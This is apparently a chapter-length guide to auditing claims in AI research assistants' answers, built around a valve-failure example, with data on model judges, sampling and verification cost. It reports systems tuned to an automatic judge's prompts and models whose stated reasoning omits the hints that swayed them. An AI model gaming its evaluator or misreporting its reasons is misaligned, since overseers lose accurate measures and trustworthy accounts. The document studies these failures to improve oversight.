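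Disorganised logs were less useful. Another system's report left out a warning about how the system had tested its own model, and all three people who audited the logs missed the omission because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

In a second test, four people with the records and an AI auditor to question found an average of 3.5 planted errors each in an hour. Four others with only the paper and code found an average of 0.25. The groups were tiny, and because only the first had the auditor, the results don't show how much of the difference came from the records and how much from the auditor.

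Tracing a claim through every intermediate text can take a lot of work. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) studied one process that produced over 100,000 of them. Its method works backwards from a claim. It picks out the relevant sentences in the final step's inputs, then looks at the texts those sentences came from, and so on. The error probably entered in the text that supports the claim even though its own inputs do not, which in the valve example is the researcher's note.

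For most companies, a sensible compromise is to save the raw records of every run but trace only the claims that fail a check and could change a decision.

### Does a tidy record show what moved the model?

A model can give a neat explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had swayed one of 12 open models, and found that the model's reasoning and visible answer diverged in 55.4% of them. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier work in which reasoning models relied on a hint but mentioned it less than 20% of the time. Citations have the same weakness, and training may not fix it. Khan and Bhuyan found that search agents trained with rewards for correct answers attached citations afterwards about as often as the model they started from.

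This is a good reason to distrust what a model writes about its own reasons, including the "reasoning steps" in a claim record, but a much weaker reason to distrust records that the surrounding program makes, such as which files it opened and what text it sent to each model. If the orchestrator received only "Cause of leak: hardened seal", the auditor can tell, without knowing the orchestrator's reasoning, that the investigator's doubt was lost before the finding reached it.

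When a model did receive a passage, the auditor can change or delete it and ask the question again, as when testing a single citation. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) runs such tests on questions about scientific documents. The tests measure how a model responds to evidence, which is what a repair has to change, though the paper acknowledges that they don't directly verify the model's reasoning.

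Saved inputs let the auditor run this test by rerunning one step instead of the whole assistant. For the valve, the auditor could give the orchestrator the original note ten times and a corrected note ("may have contributed") ten times. If nine of the first ten answers give hardening as the definite cause, but only one of the second ten does, the note is the main thing to fix. If the corrected note makes no difference, the orchestrator needs repair too.

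## Choosing and testing the checkers

The easiest checkers to use for the valve answer would be the managers who read it, but most readers don't open citations. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the browsing of 900 US adults for a month in 2025. When a Google results page had an AI-written summary, people clicked on one of the summary's sources in about 1% of visits. Managers may well open sources more often, because an order for 500 seals matters more than most searches.

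Asking people to judge an answer doesn't seem to help much. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to assess the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The highest click rate on references was about 12%, for ChatGPT, but the students were still satisfied with most of the systems.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants who checked citations trusted the answers less, although suspicious people may be more likely to check. Participants who checked random citations trusted the answers no more than answers without citations.

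A company has to assign someone to check the assistant's claims. An engineer who spends ten minutes on each claim can check about 48 in a working day and will still miss some errors, as the doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages did. A model judge costs a few cents per answer, but the result depends heavily on which judge the company picks.

### The same answers, 3% or 18% unsupported

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026), five automatic checkers judged the same cited answers about scientific literature. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% with the most lenient checker to about 18% with the strictest. Part of that range comes from differences between the systems that wrote the answers. But on a single sample of 300 citations, the most lenient checker flagged 4% as unsupported and the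 strictest flagged 18%.

The checkers also flagged different citations. AttrScore, a small model trained to check attributions, flagged 13 of the 300, and GPT-4o flagged 20. The study's agreement figures imply that they shared only 5 flags. Goo and colleagues measure this overlap as twice the number of shared flags divided by the two checkers' total, which here is 10/33, or 0.30. Across the three pairs of checkers they compared, the overlap was 0.27 to 0.30. Agreement on which citations were supported was 0.90 to 0.96, but high agreement is easy to achieve when nearly all citations pass.

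A company that switched from AttrScore to GPT-4o would therefore get a higher error rate and a mostly different list of errors to fix. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may agree more. A majority vote wouldn't reliably identify the real errors because, as Goo and colleagues point out, the checkers could agree and still be wrong. To choose a checker, the company needs to test the candidates on claims that people have already labelled.

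### From flagged claims to an error rate

Goo and colleagues tested the five checkers on SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with passages. People had labelled 137 of the 208 pairs as supported and 71 as unsupported. The last column of this table is a calculation from the other two:

| Checker | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Share flagged if 5% of claims are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore | 54% | 10% | 12% |
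| OpenScholar's checker | 92% | 50% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% | 56% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 70% | 71% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 75% | 76% |

At a 5% error rate, GPT-4o would correctly flag 4.6% of all claims and wrongly flag 51.3%, so about one in twelve of its flags would be a real error. About one in every four or five of AttrScore's flags would be correct, but it would miss nearly half of the errors.

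If the two rates are known, the auditor can work backwards from the flagged share to the true error rate:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

For AttrScore, the formula gives (12.2 − 10)/(54 − 10), which recovers the 5%. It comes from epidemiology, where it corrects for imperfect medical tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for model judges.

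The correction is only as accurate as the catch rate and false-alarm rate it uses. On another 802 SciFact pairs, AttrScore's catch rate was 48% and its false-alarm rate 6%. With those rates, the same flagged share of 12.2% would give an estimated error rate of 15%, three times the earlier estimate. The correction also divides by the difference between the two rates, which is only 0.22 for DeBERTa-NLI, so if that checker's flagged share is off by one percentage point, the estimate is off by about 4.5 points.

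Applying the SciFact rates to another kind of text can give impossible results. By those rates, GPT-4o should flag 54% of citations even if every one is sound. It flagged only 6.7% of a sample of 300 from actual answers, for which the formula gives an error rate of −124%. This is probably because an assistant's sentences usually stay closer to their passages than SciFact's claims do, so GPT-4o wrongly flags fewer of the sound ones. Goo and colleagues attribute much of the strict checkers' higher rates to false alarms. That is plausible, but the SciFact rates can't be used to estimate how many false alarms there were in these answers.

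*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the same formula to a model that decides whether two review comments make the same point, and sets the estimate to zero whenever the formula gives a negative number. A slightly negative result may be due to chance, but an auditor should treat a strongly negative one as evidence that the rates don't apply.

A judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate can differ between assistants, even on the same questions. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers to biology questions. The gap between its catch rate and false-alarm rate was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3, which is barely better than guessing. In one comparison using a single set of rates for both models, the corrected result confidently favoured the worse one. A company comparing two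 assistants should therefore label a sample of claims from each.

### Setting a threshold with 99 known errors

For some decisions, the average error rate matters less than how many errors get past the checker. Goo and colleagues control this with a *conformal threshold*. It requires a set of errors that people have confirmed and a checker that scores each claim, say from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support).

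Suppose the valve company has 99 confirmed unsupported claims and is willing to miss 10% of such errors. The checker scores all 99, and the engineers sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position

$$k = \lceil (99 + 1) \times (1 - 0.10) \rceil = 90$$

If the 90th score is 0.6, the company flags every claim that scores 0.6 or lower. If a new error comes from the same source as the 99 errors, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places the score is at or below the threshold, so the company has a 90% chance of catching the error. This holds for any checker, on average over many possible sets of 99 errors, but a bad checker flags more sound claims.

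The method requires *exchangeability*, which means that the new errors must be like the known ones, as if someone had shuffled them all together. Otherwise, it can miss far more errors than intended. When Goo and colleagues set a threshold to catch 90% of easy errors, in which the cited passage came from the right paper but didn't answer the question, it caught only 37% of SciFact's unsupported claims, where the passage was on topic. To catch 90% of those, they had to raise the threshold so far that it flagged about 46% of the citations in actual answers.

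Goo and colleagues advise companies to label at least 200 flagged citations from their own system and recalibrate. But flagged citations already have low scores, so a threshold based only on them would be too low and would miss errors that look well supported, such as "caused" where the source has "may have contributed". The labels should come from a random sample of all claims. If 5% of claims are wrong, engineers would have to check about 2,000 claims to find 99 errors.

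### Planting errors on purpose

Planting errors is much quicker than finding real ones. Suppose two engineers have checked and corrected a batch of old answers. A colleague plants 20 alterations and 20 omissions in some of the answers, leaves the rest unchanged to measure false alarms, and gives the whole batch to the checker. The checker catches 18 of the 20 alterations and 6 of the 20 omissions.

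The checker caught 24 of the 40 planted errors, or 60%, but it caught 90% of alterations (95% interval 68% to 99%) and only 30% of omissions (12% to 54%). The overall rate therefore depends on how many of each the colleague chose to plant. The checker would catch only 42% of the assistant's real errors if four fifths of them are omissions, and 78% if one fifth are.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, ran a test of this kind with 100 errors in ten psychology papers:

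| System | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments made | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial review tools. Refine.ink cost about $8.77 per error caught and GPT-5.5 about 4 cents, though Refine.ink found some errors that the other systems missed. Running the same model three times found no new errors, but pooling the results from all the systems raised the total to 93 of the 100 errors. The seven that every system missed were all omissions.

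Pooling can also add false alarms. The 11 systems in Litvak's full table made 3,641 comments on ten papers, and nobody checked how many were false alarms. Systems that commented more generally caught more problems, so part of a high score may just reflect the number of comments.

The choice of errors matters at least as much as the number. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used altered figures, reversed trends and claims stronger than the results allow. In the valve answers, the colleague could change 31 bar to 34, or "may have contributed" to "caused". Invented links need a separate test. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers swapped two columns and some rows in a table of data from published studies and asked a model to check it. The model accepted all 40 misplaced entries and gave page numbers for them. Each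 entry was a real value in the wrong place, like the curing temperature from Report 3067.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Litvak's first set was so obvious that the models caught nearly everything, and it had to be replaced with harder errors. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), people rated 50 contradictions that a language model had planted and found that 34% didn't fit the sentences around them. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which used astrophysics and machine-learning papers, the three strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors. Two open models built for reviewing machine-learning papers caught less than 3% of the errors in that field, so even specialist models need to be tested.

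There is less evidence about people. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, describes an experiment in which language models found the planted error in 7 of 13 computer science papers. The survey calls this result comparable to that of human experts but gives no score for the experts. A company should therefore give its engineers the same seeded test as the model judge, without telling either which answers contain errors.

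### What a model judge must be shown

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested whether a judge's ability matters more than the material it receives. In one example, an assistant answered that its sources didn't give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this cautious answer passed it three times. When the judge also saw the sources, it found a price per square foot in them and flagged the answer.

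Three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, then checked 1,100 claims. Balanced accuracy averages the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. Price made almost no difference to balanced accuracy. All three judges scored between 0.57 and 0.59 without the source document and between 0.78 and 0.80 with it.

They also tested what to include. These results are for 166 answers to questions, with one judge:

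| Material shown | Share of marked errors found | False alarms per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full source | 93% | 3.4 |
| Only the three source sentences nearest each claim | 91% | 3.7 |
| Full source with numbered sentences, and an instruction to cite one for each complaint | about 92% | 2.9 |

The three nearest sentences made up only 11% of the source, which is convenient for long reports. But an engineer should be wary of relying on them alone, because the sentences nearest to the claim about the hardened seal may not include the one that mentions hot water.

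A good human-written summary is a poor replacement for the source. On news summaries, a judge with the original article scored 0.77. When it also received a correct human-written summary, it scored 0.62, because it flagged sound sentences that the summary did not cover. A reference answer did help on questions with only one right answer. For the valves, a judge could safely receive the correct rated pressure, but it should check the explanation of the leak against Report 1182 rather than an older review of the same incident.

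A badly informed judge does more damage when the assistant acts on its complaints. In another test, models revised texts that had to meet stated requirements, such as a word limit. The texts met 84% of the requirements before revision, but only 70% after the models revised them using feedback from a judge that saw only the text. Models told to revise without any feedback raised the figure from 84% to 87%.

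The paper derives its predictions from a general theory of control systems. Most of the numerical predictions failed, so the measurements deserve more weight than the theory. Most of the measurements come from a single judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the main finding would likely hold with any judge, because nothing in the valve answer shows what Report 1182 says.

### Can someone oversee an answer without reading the collection?

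The managers who decide about the seals won't read 5,000 reports, and some of them may be too technical for the managers to follow. One proposal is to have two models argue for opposite answers before a judge who can't read the source. Each model may quote the source, and a program checks that the quotations are genuine. In the valve case, one model could quote Report 1182 on the hardened seal, and the other could reply by quoting Report 4410 on the twelve valves that held 40 bar.

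Kumar and colleagues cite two sets of experiments from 2024, by Khan and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues, that compared judges with and without access to the underlying article. In Khan's experiment, people who hadn't read a story answered 88% of questions about it correctly after a debate with verified quotations, compared with 60% without a debate. Kenton's group, which used models as judges, found that debate worked better than advice from a single model that might be arguing for the wrong answer.

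These results are encouraging, but both debaters had the whole text. In an archive, they would have to find the evidence first. If neither found Report 4410, the managers would hear two well-quoted arguments and still not learn about the trial. Verifying the quotations also wouldn't verify the inference drawn from them. Reports 1182 and 3067 both contain the words "batch 7", so the managers would depend on the opposing debater to notice the mix-up.

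Kumar and colleagues' own tests bear on the same question, although they weren't debates. The result for the three nearest sentences suggests that a judge can do well with a small part of the source if it is the right part. Giving the judge the wrong text can be worse than giving it none. When it received the source for a different question, its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A manager could probably check an answer using selected quotations, provided that somebody independent of the assistant had searched for contrary evidence.

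### Can a model decide which documents are relevant?

The elusion test requires people to judge hundreds of reports that the search set aside. A model could judge them in minutes, but retrieval researchers disagree about whether it should.

The arguments for using models are their lower cost and how well they rank search systems. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) compared 42 sets of relevance labels, most of them made by language models. Many of the sets ranked search systems in much the same order as human labels did, though the scores differed. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reports that models judged relevance for Microsoft's search engine Bing substantially better than outside contractors did. Human judges are also a weak standard, because two professionals' selections tend to overlap little.

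Critics reply that models are too generous. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that four small open models gave 19% to 45% of passages a higher label than people had, on a simple scale of relevant or not. The models' confidence didn't help find the mistakes, because it averaged over 95% whether they were right or wrong. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) asked models to mark the relevant passages as well. The models had trouble when only a short passage in a long document mattered, as with a single line about a faulty gauge in a maintenance log. Larger, newer models tended to be too strict instead.

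Even a small bias would be a serious problem for the valve audit. The engineers found 3 relevant reports in a sample of 600, which put estimated recall at 83%. A model that accepted those 3 but also wrongly accepted 1% of the irrelevant reports would count about 9 as relevant, and estimated recall would drop to 62%. An error that affects all search systems alike can leave their ranking unchanged, but it would still distort an estimate of how much one search missed.

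The opposite error arises from *circularity*, when the judge shares the weaknesses of the system under test. If the assistant's screener rejected Report 4410 because of its title, the same model may reject it again when judging the elusion sample, and the audit would wrongly indicate that nothing was missed. In experiments by Balog and colleagues, model judges showed a related bias towards search systems that also used language models for ranking.

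Saha and colleagues conclude that models can reduce the work but not replace people, which seems right for this test. A model from another developer could pick out likely relevant reports for a targeted search, while the engineers judge the random sample themselves.

### When the assistant has seen the test

An assistant can also score well because its developers know how the judge works. Balog and colleagues describe a retrieval competition entry that researchers built to suit the automatic judge. It came 5th in the automatic ranking and 28th when people judged the entries.

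*Insider Knowledge* measures how much a system can raise its scores when it knows how it will be judged. The researchers built a report-writing system and gave it the judge's own prompts, so that it could discard any sentence the judge would reject. They then gave it the list of key facts that people had written for the test. With both, the system scored 0.97 to 0.99 on all four measures, including coverage of key facts and citation support. When the researchers compared one of these reports with the ordinary version, they couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts.

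Some of the improvement may be real, since discarding sentences with weak citations is sensible. But the automatic score soon stops distinguishing good from very good. At TREC in 2025, the versions that filtered their citations this way all scored 0.97 to 0.99 for citation support with the automatic judge. In a different TREC task, where people judged the citations, the team's methods scored 0.59 to 0.80.

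A company can cause the same problem without meaning to. If its developers adjust the assistant after every audit until the judge finds no more faults, they will gradually fit the assistant to that judge. The auditors should therefore keep their prompts, key facts and planted errors away from the developers, and occasionally have engineers score the same answers as the judge. If the judge's scores rise and the engineers' don't, the adjustments have probably fitted the assistant to the audit without improving its answers.

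### Dividing the work between people and models

In the usual mixed team, a model flags possible errors and a person checks them. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used this arrangement on published AI papers, and people confirmed 263 of the model's 316 flags (83%). But the model caught only 60% of the 90 errors that the researchers planted, and in ordinary use nobody would look for the errors it missed.

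The 83% may also be inflated. Dietz (2026) warns in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that people who see a model's verdict first tend to accept it, especially when they are short of time. Dietz proposes having people write the list of key facts first and using the model only to look for those facts in the answers. The software for this is a prototype, and the paper doesn't test whether it produces better evaluations. The model's matches also need checking, because GPT-4.1 accepted many matches in the TREC RAG track that human assessors rejected.

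For the valve company, the choices look roughly like this:

| Checker | Likely to catch | Likely to miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager reading the answer | Claims that sound implausible | Anything that takes an open citation to see | Almost nothing |
| Engineer with the reports | Overstated causes, confused parts and batches | Details, when tired or hurried | About ten minutes a claim |
| Model judge with the cited passages | Wrong figures, reversed findings | Omissions and invented links | Cents per answer |
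| Engineers list key facts, model looks for them | Missing facts that are on the list | Facts that nobody listed | An hour or two per question, then cents per answer |

The entries are expectations, and a seeded test on the company's own answers could show any of them to be wrong. If they are right, the model judge can check every figure in the valve answer, and the engineer can spend the time on the two sentences that explain the leak. The engineer should write down a verdict on those sentences before seeing the model's, and should also recheck a random sample of the claims the model passed, because reviewing only the claims it flagged would not reveal the errors it missed.

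## Deciding how much to check and reaching a verdict

Suppose the engineer asks the assistant to write up all the V-type failures that its two searches found, and it returns 40 pages containing 400 claims. At ten minutes a claim, checking them all would take one engineer about 67 hours. The auditor has to choose which claims to check, work out what the results imply about the rest, and decide what the company may do with the answer.

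### Random, stratified and risk-based samples

In a simple random sample, every claim has the same chance of selection. Of the 400 claims, 300 rest on single sources and 100 combine several, so a random sample of 120 would include only about 30 combined claims. An auditor who expects more errors in the combined claims can use a *stratified* sample instead, which divides the claims into groups and draws at random within each. Here the auditor draws 60 from each group:

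| Group | Claims | Checked | Wrong | Estimated errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single source | 300 | 60 | 1 | 300 × 1/60 = 5 | 1 to 24 |
| Combined | 100 | 60 | 9 | 100 × 9/60 = 15 | 10 to 22 |
| All | 400 | 120 | 10 | 20 | about 14 to 40 |

The estimated error rate is 20/400, or 5%, and three quarters of the errors are in combined claims. Dividing the 10 errors by the 120 claims checked would give 8.3%, which is too high because half the sample came from a group with only a quarter of the claims. (If a model judge did the checking, the counts first need correcting for its own mistakes.)

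A *risk-based* sample consists of the claims most likely to be wrong. In the system that Ahuja and colleagues built for clinical trial data, two agents extract the same table separately, and people review mainly the entries where the agents disagree. These entries made up 15.6% of the table but contained 40% of its errors. If reviewers corrected all of those errors, accuracy would rise from 91.7% to 95.2%, compared with 93.0% if they reviewed the same number of entries chosen at random.

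Risk-based samples are therefore good for finding errors, but they can't provide an overall error rate. About 27% of the flagged entries were wrong, compared with an estimated 10.5% of the whole table. Hand-picked claims have the same problem. An auditor who picks suspicious claims will probably overestimate the error rate, and one who picks claims from familiar reports may underestimate it. No formula can correct for this, because nobody knows how likely each claim was to be picked. An auditor can use both kinds of sample but should report them separately.

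### What a clean sample still allows

If an auditor checks $k$ random claims and finds no errors, the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses this bound to work out when a company can stop reviewing AI drafts. If a sample of 60 claims contains no errors, the bound is 4.9%. In a 400-claim answer, that would mean up to nearly 20 errors, or slightly fewer because the sample is a sizeable part of the answer. Lowering the bound to 1% requires checking 299 claims and finding no errors.

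Factories have long used a similar method, *acceptance sampling*. An inspector tests a fixed number of items from a batch and accepts the batch if no more than a set number are defective. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig published standard tables for this in 1944. Every such plan will reject some good batches and accept some bad ones. Suppose the valve company checks 60 claims per answer and accepts only answers with no errors in the sample. It would reject 45% of answers with a 1% error rate and accept 5% of those with a 5% error rate. If it tolerated one error, it would reject only 12% of the better answers but accept 19% of the worse ones. To lower both risks, the company would have to check more claims per answer.

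Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, apply this reasoning to long AI texts. If $f$ of an answer's $n$ claims are false and the auditor checks $b$ at random, the chance of missing every false claim is

$$\binom{n-f}{b} \Big/ \binom{n}{b}$$

If two of an answer's 400 claims are false, an auditor who checks 60 claims at random has a 72% chance of missing both. Suppose the auditor initially thought the answer was equally likely to have no false claims or two. A clean sample would raise the probability that it has none only from 50% to 58%.

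Adding true claims to an answer makes its false ones easier to miss. With two false claims and five checks, an answer of 10 claims has a 22% chance of passing and an answer of 80 claims has an 88% chance. For a passing answer to have an 80% chance of being sound, the auditor would have to check 5 claims of 10 or 40 of 80. Bańka and Chudziak suggest either checking more claims as answers get longer or limiting answer length. The effect is much weaker if the number of errors grows with the answer, as it probably often does. When a fifth of the claims in unsound answers were false at every length, the chance that a passing answer was sound fell only from 82% to 76% as answers got longer.

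### Claims that carry the conclusion

Some false claims matter more than others, unlike defective bolts in a batch. Missing two false claims may be tolerable if they concern inspection dates, but not if they are the reason for ordering 500 seals. The auditor should therefore check every claim the conclusion depends on, however few errors the random sample contains.

To find the claims that the recommendation depends on, the auditor asks of each claim behind it whether the company would still take the recommended action if that claim were false. Suppose there are 12 such claims. The result of checking each one counts towards the error rate only if the random draw also picked that claim.

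These claims may also be the hardest for a model to check. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had people label 1,913 claims from models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question, and all six models tested verified those less accurately than the supplementary claims.

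One expert may not be enough either. In *DeepFact*, PhD-level experts checked important and risky claims from research reports in their own fields, and got only 60.8% of the hidden test claims right. Having a second engineer check the 12 valve claims separately would take two more hours.

### Results that should not be averaged

By this point the auditor has results for search recall, support, distortion, links between passages, coverage of key facts, and the weighing of evidence. Averaging them into one score would let a strong result, such as accurate citations, hide a serious failure, such as the missing laboratory trial.

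A single measure can hide a failure, as accuracy does when few documents are relevant. In a screening test on 9,695 articles that Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed, the most accurate model missed 63.3% of the relevant evidence. Another measure weighted each missed article ten times as heavily as an unnecessary one, and the model that ranked first on it missed only 5.8%. Shafqat and colleagues scored four AI systems separately on screening, extraction, analysis and synthesis, and none was best at all four.

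The verdict should instead depend on the worst finding that affects the decision:

| Verdict | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Accept | The audit found no major error, and the remaining uncertainty is small enough for this decision |
| Accept for limited use | The answer is reliable for a narrower purpose, such as a reading list |
| Repair | It has major errors, but someone can find and correct them for less than a new answer would cost |
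| Reject | Errors are widespread, or the search missed so much that correcting the text wouldn't help |

### The audit report for the valve answer

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Answer | 40 pages, 400 claims; model version and full log saved |
| Collection | 5,000 reports on the file list of 1 November 2026 |
| Purpose | To decide whether to replace parts, and which ones |
| Search | Estimated recall 83% (63% to 96%), from a random sample of 600 unflagged reports |
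| Support | 1 of 60 single-source claims wrong; about 5 of 300 (1 to 24) |
| Distortion | One of the 12 decisive claims has "caused" where Report 1182 has "may have contributed". **Major** |
| Links | 9 of 60 combined claims wrong; about 15 of 100 (10 to 22). One decisive claim confuses two different "batch 7"s. **Major** |
| Coverage | 7 of 8 vital facts. The trial in Report 4410 is missing. **Major** |
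| Weighing | Four reports of one laboratory test counted as four sources for worn coating. **Major** |
| Verdict | **Repair.** Nobody should order seals or recoat valves on the basis of this version |
| Reason | The stated causes are unreliable, but most of the estimated errors are in the 100 combined claims, which engineers can check in full |
| Repairs | Correct the errors found, add Report 4410, check the other 40 combined claims, and rewrite the section on causes |
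| Time spent | 44 hours |
| Valid until | New reports on V-type valves arrive, or someone changes the text |

Checking the other 40 combined claims would take about seven hours and should uncover about six more errors. About four errors would then remain among the unchecked single-source claims, though there could be as many as 23. If estimated recall had been 40%, the auditor should have rejected the answer, because most of the evidence would have been missing.

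Someone who needed only a list of reports to read could have accepted the same answer. The verdict depends on the answer's purpose as well as its text, so the audit report has to state both the verdict and the purpose.

### What checking costs

The 44 hours consist of 22 for checking 132 claims at ten minutes each, 20 for two engineers to judge the 600 sampled reports at a minute each, and 2 for listing key facts. The ten minutes is only a planning figure. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) notes that the time depends on how new the claim is, what evidence is available, how much the checker knows and what is at stake. The annotators for Niwa and colleagues needed about three minutes and $2.50 per check, for a total of 294 hours when three people each labeled 1,952 claims. But they had up to ten preselected web pages for each claim and didn't have to reconstruct an argument from several reports.

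It makes sense to automate the checks with definite answers first, such as whether every quotation appears in the cited report. A model judge can then check the claims that rely on a single source.

Several studies have measured whether AI still saves time after people check its work. *How Much Time Does Artificial Intelligence Really Save in Evidence Synthesis?*, a systematic review, included 56 studies of literature reviewing but couldn't pool them because they reported time so differently. The individual results mostly show modest savings:

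- Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared the two methods within six real reviews. Having a person verify a model's data extraction took a median of 41 minutes less per study than having people do all of it. Major errors were about as common (2.5% against 2.7%).
- In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two researchers took 83 seconds per extraction task with AI and 114 without it, and were slightly more accurate with it.
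- Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review*, had two researchers review the same topic. The one with AI tools finished in 90.5 hours and the other in 117.75, but the AI-assisted draft needed 27 hours of revisions against 18.25. The finished reviews shared only 4 of their 38 references. With one person per method, the difference may have more to do with the people than the tools.

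In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that review and rework removed most of a model's speed advantage. Their professional tasks took experts an average of 404 minutes to do and 109 minutes to review. GPT-5 produced its attempts 90 times as fast as the experts. Once the researchers added the time to review each attempt and redo the bad ones, the speedup fell to 1.12 times, or 1.39 times if the expert let the model try repeatedly. With GPT-4o, the work took longer than without AI. Both models are old, but Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speedup to about 3.6 times even if every attempt were perfect.

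Time saved also has to be weighed against the errors that get through. Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task, which gives the longest an error can take to fix before the tool stops being worthwhile. In one experiment, consultants used GPT-4 on a task chosen because the model did it badly. Those who also had an overview of prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than consultants without AI, but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. Using the model was worthwhile only if fixing a wrong answer took less than 11.5/0.245, or about 47 minutes.

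### Does checking everything cancel the benefit?

Lawyers have argued most directly about how much to check. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that because lawyers must not mislead a court, any time AI saves them creates a matching need to check its output by hand, so its net value is "often negligible". Yuvaraj presents this as a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025).

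A reply in Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that Yuvaraj has no time measurements. It also argues that lawyers already check junior colleagues' work, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one. A practitioner answered in the comments that an invented case takes especially long to check because the lawyer has to search for something that doesn't exist. The practitioner added that someone must also check what the AI left out. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) takes a middle position, in which checking requires little effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work.

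Better models may not settle how much checking is needed. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that a better generator can produce many more texts with little extra effort, while someone has to check each one. In Lijo's model of a worker who checks just enough, if an error takes five minutes to find on average, a tenfold fall in the error rate saves only about 12 minutes of checking per draft. This holds until errors become so rare that checking is no longer worthwhile.

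The extraction studies count against the strong form of the paradox, since people verified the model's work and still saved time. But they were checking values against single papers, which is much easier than checking a combined claim. The assistant saves time only if checking its answer is faster than producing one by hand. For the valve report, checking all 400 claims, along with the search and the key facts, would take about 89 hours. One engineer working without the assistant would need 83 hours just to screen the archive, before reading any report in full or starting to write. The assistant therefore still saves time here even with full checking, but it might save none on a question that an engineer could answer from three familiar reports.

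Much larger savings usually require people to leave most of the material unchecked. The UK government's tool Consult sorted responses to a review of the water industry, which received more than 50,000. According to Think Digital Partners (2025), the tool took about two hours and experts then spent 22 hours reviewing its output. If it processed all 50,000, the experts spent an average of about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can't have read them all. Leaving most responses unread may be fine for finding broad themes, but it would be a poor way to check the cause of a specific event, such as a valve leak.

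### When to audit again

Auditing one answer gives little evidence about the next. If an assistant's first audited answer passes, the formula for clean samples gives an upper limit of 95% for the share of its answers that would fail. Even 400 claims in that answer don't lower this limit, because they all come from one run on one topic. An assistant that does well on valves could still fail on pumps if the pumps' part numbers are more confusing.

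A company that could tolerate bad answers 5% of the time would need 59 clean audits in a row, on the same kind of question, before it could stop reviewing every answer. If it could tolerate only 1%, it would need 299. Lijo had 140 AI-written financial briefs checked and found no errors, which put the error rate below about 2.1%. In that scenario, checking was worth its cost only if more than 4.5% of briefs had errors, so the company could have skipped it.

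A record of clean audits applies only to the version that was audited. In *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools*, Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026) describe two researchers who tested ChatGPT in 2023 and found that two thirds of the papers it listed didn't exist. The researchers recommended against using it for research. Two years later they repeated the test with its Deep Research tool and recommended using it. A new version can also be worse, as some of the newer models in the citation tests were. After a change of model, prompt or screening rule, the company should restart the count of clean audits and retest any model judge that changed.

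An out-of-date error rate can make checkers careless. Lijo gave an AI reviewer briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When told the rate was 3%, the reviewer looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none with the true rate. People may react differently, but a company that relies on last year's audit misinforms its checkers in much the same way.

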